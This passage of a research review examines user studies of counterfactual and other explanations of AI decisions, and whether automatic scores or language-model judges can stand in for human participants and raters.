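| Task | App | Matches, alcohol | Matches, chemicals | Explanation that led to more matches |
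|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the app | Right | 66% | 56% | No difference |
| Decide for oneself | Right | 63% | 57% | Counterfactual |
| Predict the app | Wrong | 42% | 52% | No difference |
| Decide for oneself | Wrong | 43% | 53% | No difference |

In the first experiment, people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's decisions no better with them, as in the earlier study. In the second, counterfactuals led to better decisions. Celar and Byrne think counterfactuals are more useful when people reason about their own choices, because people often use them to plan what to do next time.

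However, the advantage was uneven. Counterfactuals led to better decisions in 8 of the 16 cases and causal explanations in 6. In a further analysis, counterfactuals helped more when the person was under the limit or the chemical was safe, and causal explanations helped more when the result was bad. In both situations, the better explanation was the one that mentioned the danger. For example, someone under the limit might read that he would have been over it on an empty stomach. So the benefit may have come from a reminder of the danger rather than from the counterfactual form. The heart patient got the bad result, "high risk", so a causal explanation might help him more.

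When the app was always wrong, people did not consider counterfactuals reliably more helpful. With alcohol, they seem to have relied on what they already knew, and they disagreed with the app more often than not. With chemicals, they had no such knowledge, and their answers matched the app's about half the time. Neither version of the app was mostly accurate with occasional mistakes, so the experiments do not show whether counterfactuals help people catch such mistakes. The experiments also had no group without explanations, so they can't show whether either kind was better than no explanation.

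Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study that comes closer to the doctor's situation. It looked at an app that recommended insulin doses, and some participants saw rules that explained why the app had recommended one dose rather than another. They reported understanding the app better than people without explanations did, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

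### How many changes should a counterfactual make?

Many methods are designed to change as few facts as possible, on the assumption that people prefer simple explanations. Keane and colleagues cite experiments by Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with one.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024) asked 280 people to rate explanations of a small network's predictions about whether borrowers were good credit risks. Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation. Plain explanations listed the most important facts. Counterfactuals described changes that would have altered the prediction. Complex counterfactuals added an "even if" clause about a change that would not have altered it. Each explanation mentioned one, two or three facts.

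Across all three forms, people rated explanations with one fact understandable less than 75% of the time, compared with more than 80% for two or three facts. They rated explanations detailed enough about 35% of the time with one fact, 50% with two, and 60% with three. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that medium complexity is a "sweet spot".

This conclusion fits the three forms together better than it fits ordinary counterfactuals alone. People found counterfactuals about equally understandable with one, two or three changes. Plain explanations became more understandable as they got longer, while the complex ones became less so. The results suggest that an extra "even if" clause can make an explanation too complicated. But no ordinary counterfactual had more than three changes, so the results don't show how many it can contain before people value it less.

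People may also rate a longer explanation highly because it seems more complete, even if it is harder to act on. A patient might find it informative that lower blood pressure, cholesterol and weight would together have produced "low risk", but he would have to change all three.

### The smallest change or one that a person can make

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) points out that Wachter and colleagues already doubted that the smallest change would always be the most helpful. A change that looks small on paper can be impossible for a particular person, while a larger one may be easy.

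In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) tested whether people are more willing to follow suggestions that require smaller changes. They recruited 362 people who were interested in a car loan. Participants entered their own details, learned that an imaginary lender had rejected them, and saw suggested changes that the lender's AI system had supposedly generated. The researchers built the suggestions from the profiles of real people with higher incomes. A suggestion might include a promotion, another degree or a better score on an English test. Some suggestions were much closer to the participant's profile than others, changing fewer facts and changing them less.

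How acceptable people found a suggestion was unrelated to how far it was from their current situation. They were most willing to act on the smallest changes, but beyond those, their willingness stayed the same as the distance grew. Keeping changes minimal therefore has some value to people who want to act, but slightly shortening a long list of changes may not help them. People were also responding to an imaginary loan, and they might behave differently if they really had to earn another degree.

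Upadhyay and colleagues measured results instead of willingness. Their participants played career counselors for students whose internship applications an algorithm had rejected. The participants chose courses for each student to take before reapplying, aiming for acceptance in as few semesters as possible. Some saw a counterfactual that described what would have led to acceptance, and others saw *reason codes*, a list of the factors that had counted most in the decision.

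The participants also had a course timetable, which the algorithm was not given. In one condition, the courses in the counterfactual fit the timetable. In the other, following the counterfactual meant a delay. For example, the counterfactual might include a statistics course that starts next year when a programming course this semester would have been enough.

Students were accepted about as often with either explanation. But when the timetable conflicted with the counterfactual, participants who saw the counterfactual chose slower plans than those who saw reason codes. Most participants with counterfactuals said they had focused on getting the student accepted rather than on doing so quickly. Those with reason codes more often considered both acceptance and speed.

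In another experiment, participants who saw two counterfactuals got more students accepted than those who saw reason codes, but their plans were still slower when the timetable conflicted with the advice. This gives some support to Wachter and colleagues' recommendation to provide several counterfactuals. People liked reason codes least in all three of Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments, although the codes worked at least as well as a single counterfactual.

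The heart patient could have a similar problem. If he can't tolerate the drugs that would lower his blood pressure to 110, a counterfactual about blood pressure leaves him with no next step. He would learn from a list of the most important factors that cholesterol also matters, but not how far he would have to lower it.

Another solution is to ask people what they can change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) followed 41 people through two days of credit scenarios and found support for estimating how hard each change is for each individual. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (2025), people did better on the study's tasks with counterfactuals that took their feedback into account than with those from DiCE, a standard program. They also trusted the explanations and relied on the suggestions more, which helps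 only if the suggestions are good.

### A chatbot that explains counterfactuals

Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025), in *Show Me How*, used a language model to make counterfactuals more practical. They were concerned that ordinary methods could produce dangerous advice, such as telling an 80-year-old with a heart condition to take up intensive running. In their system, a network predicted heart disease risk from a table of health facts, and DiCE generated counterfactuals that changed only facts a patient could influence, such as weight. A chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo turned these into step-by-step advice, and users could ask questions or say that a suggestion was impractical.

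The 34 participants had little or no experience with AI applications, and 14 of them were new to chatbots. They played the role of patients and completed three tasks. In the first, 82% found the main reasons for a risk score; in the second, 94% found how to lower it; and in the third, 88% correctly worked out the effect of a particular change. People who had used chatbots before scored about 19% higher than those who had not, a reliable difference.

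Experienced users asked more follow-up questions than novices, and more of them checked the advice against the system's charts (65% versus 29%). One novice thanked the chatbot and promised to follow its instructions. Yet novices trusted the system about as much as experienced users did. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect overreliance, but they did not measure it. Doing so would have required giving people some wrong advice to see whether they accepted it.

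The study had no group that saw the counterfactuals without the chatbot. The high success rates therefore don't show whether the conversation helped, or whether the charts and the original counterfactuals would have been enough.

The chatbot may also have made users more likely to forget that a counterfactual describes only the network's behavior. When a chatbot presents a change as medical advice and adds plausible reasons, users may expect the change to improve their health, not just their risk score.

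### A tool for exploring decisions about text

In *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (2024), Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues introduced LLM Analyzer, a tool for understanding a language model's decisions about text. People use it to explore many changed versions of a prompt instead of reading one finished explanation.

The tool divides each sentence into segments that it can remove without breaking the grammar. In "The patient reports trouble sleeping and intense pain in the neck", it can't remove "neck" and leave "in", so it treats "in the neck" as one segment. It can remove "intense" alone, but if it removes "pain", it must also remove "intense" and "in the neck". It can remove either of the two complaints but not both. These rules allow 13 shorter versions of the sentence, while deleting words freely would allow more than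 2,000. Users can also merge segments or replace them, for example by changing "neck" to "stomach".

Cheng and colleagues ran the removal method on 5,000 sentences. It produced about 46 versions per sentence, and a grammar checker found no new grammatical errors in 97.2% of them. A grammatical version may still be a misleading test, because removing a fact about a patient can change which treatment is right.

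The user then chooses a condition to check, such as whether the answer names a certain drug. The tool runs each version five times, records how often the answer meets the condition, and colors each segment by its estimated influence. In the paper's example, GPT-3.5 recommends the antibiotic nitrofurantoin for a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant. The drug is no longer suitable at 38 weeks. When the user changes 22 weeks to 38, the model usually stops recommending it, but not always.

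Eight people, seven of whom already knew methods for explaining AI, tried the tool on a question that GPT-3.5 had answered. On a five-point scale, they rated its usefulness at 4.62 for seeing what the model would answer if the text changed and 4.38 for finding a change that would alter the answer, but only 3.75 for understanding why the model had given its answer. Nearly all looked for small changes by selecting the versions of the text that changed the answer and sorting them by the number of words left. One participant found that removing two seemingly irrelevant segments made the model answer incorrectly.

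The tool has already run the model on every version it shows, so users can see how the model responded. This is an important advantage over counterfactuals that a model proposes for its own decisions, which often fail or overshoot. But the participants did not compare the tool with another method or use it to make real decisions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the lack of practical tasks, and warn that so many options can take a lot of effort to use.

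### Why results from tables may not apply to text

Few studies have tested whether counterfactuals help people with decisions about text. In *iFlip* (2026), participants rated edited texts but did not use them for a task. Two larger studies, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) with 167 people and *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) with 206, also collected ratings. The closest controlled test is Hase and Bansal's small experiment with film reviews. It found no measurable benefit from step-by-step edits, but it used a simple network rather than a modern language model.

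The small improvement in predictions of SafeLimit may not carry over to explanations of language models. Participants saw the same five kinds of fact in every case and could gradually learn how the app used them. A doctor who reads a counterfactual about one patient's notes may find that the next patient's notes contain none of the same words. The SafeLimit counterfactuals were also valid, because the researchers calculated them from the app's formula. A language model's own counterfactual may be wrong, and none of these experiments shows how people would respond to a mixture of valid and invalid ones.

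The preference for two or three changes has no clear equivalent in text either, because a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning or make it absurd. The participant instructions in *iFlip* include the sentence "The company reported lower profits this sports quarter", where adding "sports" changes the prediction from business to sports. The edit is valid and about as small as possible, but the resulting sentence is unnatural.

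Advice about what to change also works differently. The heart patient can't honestly report lower blood pressure on the form without lowering it, but a job applicant can reword her résumé without changing anything about herself. If a language model would have accepted her with a computer science degree, she would need years to earn one. But if writing "led" instead of "helped to run" would have been enough, she can make the change in seconds, and the employer has learned that its system's decision depends on her choice of words.

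## Can automatic scores or model judges replace human participants?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often automate part of them. Instead of asking people to rate an explanation, they may calculate a score, such as edit distance, or ask a language model for the rating. They may also have a language model do the participants' task, such as predicting another model's answers.

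An automatic score or a model's rating can at best predict how people would rate an explanation. It can't show whether the explanation would help them, because people's ratings were a poor guide to usefulness in Hase and Bansal's experiment and to precision in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

Researchers don't need human participants to check whether a counterfactual is valid, because they can run the model again. Automatic scores are less reliable when they stand in for something they don't measure. For example, researchers often assume that the best test questions are those where a small edit flips the model's answer. Hong and Roth calculated how often this happened (the flip rate) in seven sets of edited yes/no questions, and had people predict a model's answers to them with and without explanations. Explanations helped people most on the set with the lowest flip rate (35%), by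 6 percentage points, compared with 4 points on the set with the highest (53%). These gains could be due to chance, since each set had about 100 predictions, but they give no reason to choose test questions by flip rate.

### Predicting people's ratings

*Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* tested whether language models could predict people's ratings of counterfactuals. The researchers showed 206 people 30 counterfactuals, many about common test cases such as income and diabetes. Participants rated each one on eight qualities: overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability, fairness and complexity. The researchers excluded 10 people whose answers looked careless, averaged the remaining ratings, and sorted the averages into "low", "medium" and "high".

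Several language models then predicted these categories, before and after training on most of the ratings. In one test, the training data could include other ratings of the same counterfactual. In the other, the researchers held back all ratings of six counterfactuals. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Some ratings held back: before training | After | Whole counterfactuals held back: before training | After |
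|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 85% | 50% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 85% | 59% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 63% | not trained | 58% | not trained |

The right half of the table is the fairer test. Ratings of most qualities were correlated, so a model that had learned people found a counterfactual satisfying could guess that they also found it feasible.

For the six new counterfactuals, training raised the larger Llama model's accuracy on overall satisfaction from 50% to 88%. Its accuracy on trust, meaning whether people believed the suggested changes would work, stayed at 50%. It predicted understandability perfectly, but the researchers had worded every explanation clearly, and none averaged below 3.9 out of 6. These figures are very rough because each quality had only six ratings. The 81% accuracy across all qualities comes from 48 ratings, so its margin of error is about 11 points.

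The researchers also warn that developers who adjust explanations to score well with such a model may end up optimizing for its ratings instead of what people prefer. They recommend using the model to complement human ratings.

### Whose ratings?

Averaging ratings hides disagreement among raters. Suppose a counterfactual suggests that a patient take up running. If half the raters call this completely feasible (6) and the other half call it very unfeasible (1), the average is 3.5 and the category is "medium", which nobody chose. Both groups may be right about what is feasible for them, so a model that predicts "medium" matches the average but no individual rater's view.

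The same researchers trained the larger Llama model on the ratings of four people with different patterns of answers. Accuracy reached 87% to 90% for three people, but rose only from 58% to 66% for the fourth. That person may have answered inconsistently, or may have had reasons the model could not learn from so few examples. The researchers consider the result tentative.

Expertise matters too, because a doctor may reject an explanation that impresses a layperson. The 206 raters only had to be adults fluent in English, so a model that reproduced their ratings perfectly might still mispredict how the heart patient's doctor would rate an explanation.

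### Explanations that sway the rater

Rationales can change a rater's opinion of the answer they defend. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) found in *Arguments that Alter Minds* that rationales do not always shift people's and models' opinions in the same direction. The researchers took 100 commonsense questions, each with its correct answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each answer. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for the correct answer, "bedroom", was that bedrooms are quiet and private, and the argument against it was that many people share theirs.

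Five people rated the plausibility of each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, five after reading the argument against it, and five after reading both. Seventeen language models also rated the answers. The table shows how much a single argument changed the average rating compared with no argument, averaged over the study's two sets of questions.

| Argument | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
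|---|---|---|---|
| For the correct answer | −0.35 | +0.26 | +0.37 |
| For the wrong answer | +0.46 | +0.96 | +0.87 |
| Against the correct answer | −1.24 | −1.72 | −1.15 |
| Against the wrong answer | −0.47 | −0.75 | −0.46 |

People rated correct answers as less plausible after reading an argument for them, while the models rated them as more plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't expect anyone to argue for something obvious, so the argument raises doubts. The human ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters may explain part of the drop. But a researcher who used only models to test whether arguments make correct answers more convincing to people would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

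The human ratings are also limited because all the raters were English speakers in the United States, and Palta and colleagues note that common sense varies between cultures.

Models can also be too easy to convince. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that can process images. Each model saw an image, a question and an answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers and 23.3% of the right ones. With an ordinary justification, they rejected 29.7% of the wrong answers and 12.6% of the right ones. Chains of thought and deliberately persuasive arguments had similar effects.

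Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory to interpret this change. Let W be the share of wrong answers that a model rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects:

- discrimination = z(W) − z(R)
- threshold = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination measures how well the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A lower threshold means the model accepts answers more readily.

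Calculated from the averages above, discrimination is nearly the same without an explanation (0.54) as with one (0.61), while the threshold falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations therefore made the models more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but did not clearly improve their ability to tell them apart. Explanations had much the same effect on people in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

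Adding a rationale can raise the grade a model gives a wrong answer, which is a problem for anyone who uses models to grade answers that come with rationales. Telling the models to judge conservatively made them reject more wrong answers on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Explanation-like text with no specific content did not make them accept more answers, so they were responding to the content of the explanations and not just to extra text.

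### Models in place of participants

Hong and Roth's experiment lets us compare people and models on the same kind of task. The 28 participants were students, most of whom used language models often. They saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and an edited version of the question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the edited version. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. Two model judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, made the same kind of prediction about GPT-4 and two other models.

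Explanations raised accuracy by an average of 30 to 32 percentage points for GPT-3.5, the weaker judge, and 15 to 16 for GPT-4.1. The students' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance. Practice may also account for some of this gain, since the students always saw the explanations in the second round. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

The comparison exaggerates the difference between models and people. The students worked on edited versions of only 50 questions, while the judges had a larger set. The judges could also decline to make a prediction, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, but the students had to choose yes or no. The table shows the effect for edited questions written by a Llama model, with GPT-3.5 as the judge and GPT-4's chains of thought as the explanations.

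| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the judge made a prediction | 55% | 88% |
| Correct predictions, as a share of all questions | 46% | 76% |
| Correct predictions, as a share of those made | 84% | 87% |
| Students' correct predictions | 58% | 58% |

Most of the judge's 30-point gain came from declining less often. If it had tossed a coin for every question it declined, its accuracy would have risen from 69% to 82%, a gain of about 14 points. If it had predicted those answers as accurately as the others, the gain would have been about 3 points. The explanations probably helped the judge more than the students, but by a much smaller margin than in the published figures.

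The judges' individual predictions were also a poor substitute for the students'. GPT-3.5 matched the students' predictions 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1, though the stronger judge, matched the students only about 57% of the time in both rounds. These rates are low for yes/no predictions. Two observers who are right 63% and 80% of the time would agree about 58% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated.

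The students also wrote down how they made each prediction, and Hong and Roth used these notes to describe four types of case. Explanations could help when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 applied again. For example, one explanation said that eligible students can get free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant used this to predict what GPT-4 would answer about guaranteed lunches.

In other cases, people had little room to improve. When an edit changed only one word, such as "all" to "some", they usually expected the same answer as before. They were right on 82% of these questions without an explanation and 84% with one.

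Explanations were less useful when the edit removed the reason for the original answer. For example, GPT-4 had answered that no one could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. It explained that Oscars have a different shape and weight, and that they exist to honor acting. The edited question supposed that someone had modified the Oscars to match the pins' size, shape and weight. The first reason suggests that GPT-4 would now answer yes, while the second suggests that it would still answer no. On questions of this type, explanations raised students' accuracy only from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

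Some explanations led people away from a correct prediction. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous. Hong and Roth chose these examples to illustrate each type of case and did not count how often each type occurred, so we can't tell from the notes how much each contributed to the small overall gain.

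The judges also differed from people in which questions explanations helped most. The students gained most on questions with added background facts, while GPT-4.1 gained least on them, improving by 1 to 2 points with GPT-4's explanations. The students' gains are too uncertain for a firm comparison, but a researcher who used GPT-4.1 to choose test questions would have discarded the set on which they improved most.

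### Well-written narratives, tested on models

*Quality Without Usefulness* used language models in place of human participants throughout. A small program forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote short narratives describing how important each input was to the forecast. In an earlier study, a language model had graded such narratives between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then did five tasks with and without the narratives.

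| Task | Accuracy without narrative | Accuracy with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 42% | 39% |
| The same, with a placebo group | 45% | 48% (placebo 46%) |
| Predict how a changed input would affect the forecast | 53% | 58% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36% | 41% |
| Spot forecasts based on distorted data | 30% | 15% |

Narratives did not reliably improve accuracy on any task, but the experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit. On the first task, for example, the odds of a correct answer with a narrative could plausibly have been between about 0.5 and 1.5 times the odds without one.

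Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no narrative, 3.90 with a placebo narrative about a different week, and 3.95 with the right narrative. The evidence that the placebo raised confidence is borderline, since a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the placebo had no effect.

For the last task, the researchers distorted the past data so that consumption looked too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. When given narratives that described these data as if they made sense, the models identified only half as many of the unreliable forecasts, but accepted 98% of the reliable ones instead of 95%. By Cai and colleagues' measures, discrimination was 1.12 without narratives and 1.08 with them. As with the image questions, the text mainly made the models more likely to accept what they were shown.

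All these results come from two language models, which had also written the narratives. The researchers suggest that fluent text acts as a sign of credibility, an idea from human psychology, but acknowledge that the experiments provide no direct evidence about people. They think the gap between quality and usefulness may be larger in people. This needs to be tested with human participants, because in Hong and Roth's results, explanations affected models' accuracy much more than people's.

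### Reproducing published studies

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, set a more modest goal for models. They wanted to know whether models would rank different kinds of explanation in the same *order* as people, even if their scores differed. Let h be the average human result with an explanation, m the average result for a model, and e = m − h the model's error. If people do better with explanation A than with explanation B, the model is certain to do so as well if

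|e_A − e_B| < h_A − h_B

In the SafeLimit experiment, people's accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals and 59.0% with the decision alone. A model that scored 20 points higher than people in both conditions would preserve this order, but one that scored 20 points higher with counterfactuals and 26 points higher with the decision alone would reverse it, with 83.6% and 85.0%. The smaller the difference between people's results, the less error it takes to reverse the order.

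Kenny and colleagues adapted five human studies for 14 models that can process both text and images. Three of the studies compared three conditions each:

| Human study | Order found in people, best first | Exact matches | Partial matches | Mostly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict SafeLimit | Counterfactual, causal, decision only | 8 models | 5 | 1 |
| Predicting people's incomes | AI advice with similar cases, no advice, AI advice with important features | 4 | 10 | 0 |
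| Improving a classifier's training data | Information about data and model, data only, model only | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Three conditions can be ordered in six ways, so by chance about two or three of the 14 models would have matched each study's order exactly. The results are better than that, but the models are not 14 independent tests because related models may make the same mistakes. GPT-5 mini was the only model to match all three orders exactly. Two recent Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, matched the first two but mostly reversed the third.

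In the other two studies, people rated how willing they were to act. The models' rankings of six ways to explain a film recommendation correlated with people's rankings at between 0.41 and 0.90. For loan advice, all 14 models gave lower willingness ratings as the required changes grew, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.76. Kenny and colleagues treat this as agreement with Tominaga and colleagues' results. But people's willingness in that study leveled off after the smallest changes, so a model whose ratings kept falling would get a high correlation without reproducing that pattern.

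The human rankings were also uncertain because Kenny and colleagues based them on average results, whether or not the differences were statistically reliable. In the SafeLimit experiment, only the difference between counterfactuals and the decision alone was reliable, so a model that ranked causal explanations in the middle may have matched a chance result.

The models did not do exactly the same tasks as people either. For SafeLimit, Kenny and colleagues replaced the facts about alcohol with invented data and unnamed features, since models probably know the real formula. For the loan and film studies, they could not obtain all the original materials. They also tried a task in which participants identify someone's profession from a short biography, which was the closest of their tasks to a language model's decisions about text. The models did so well unaided that explanations could help little,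 and the researchers left this task out of their main results.

Running a model more often does not solve these problems. With 100 runs, about 93% of the comparisons between conditions came out the same way as in a model's full results. This shows that the model's ranking of the conditions is repeatable, not that it matches people's ranking. Repeated runs also don't reproduce the differences in knowledge and attention between, for example, a cardiologist and a patient.

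### When a stand-in is defensible

The answer depends on the researcher's claim. Another model is a reasonable observer for testing whether an explanation contains information about a model's behavior, and people's failure to use that information would not disprove the claim that it is there. The researcher still needs a condition without explanations, and the observer should have to answer every question. To claim that the explanation helps doctors, the researcher needs results from doctors.

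Stand-ins can also help researchers decide what to test on people. A team with ten kinds of explanation could try them on models from several families, then test the most promising ones in a human experiment. Kenny and colleagues' results suggest that this works best when the explanations are very different and have large effects. It is riskier for two versions of the same rationale, because people's results may differ by only a point or two. The team should also include some low-ranked explanations in the human experiment, to check whether the models ranked a good one too low.

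Using a model in place of human raters is most defensible when researchers have trained it on ratings from the intended readers and checked it against ratings of explanations outside its training data. They should report the spread of opinions as well as the average. Ratings from the general public need not cost much. Palta and colleagues paid about $1,000 for their full study, which collected 3,000 ratings. Experts' time costs more, but researchers need some expert ratings to tell whether a model predicts them.
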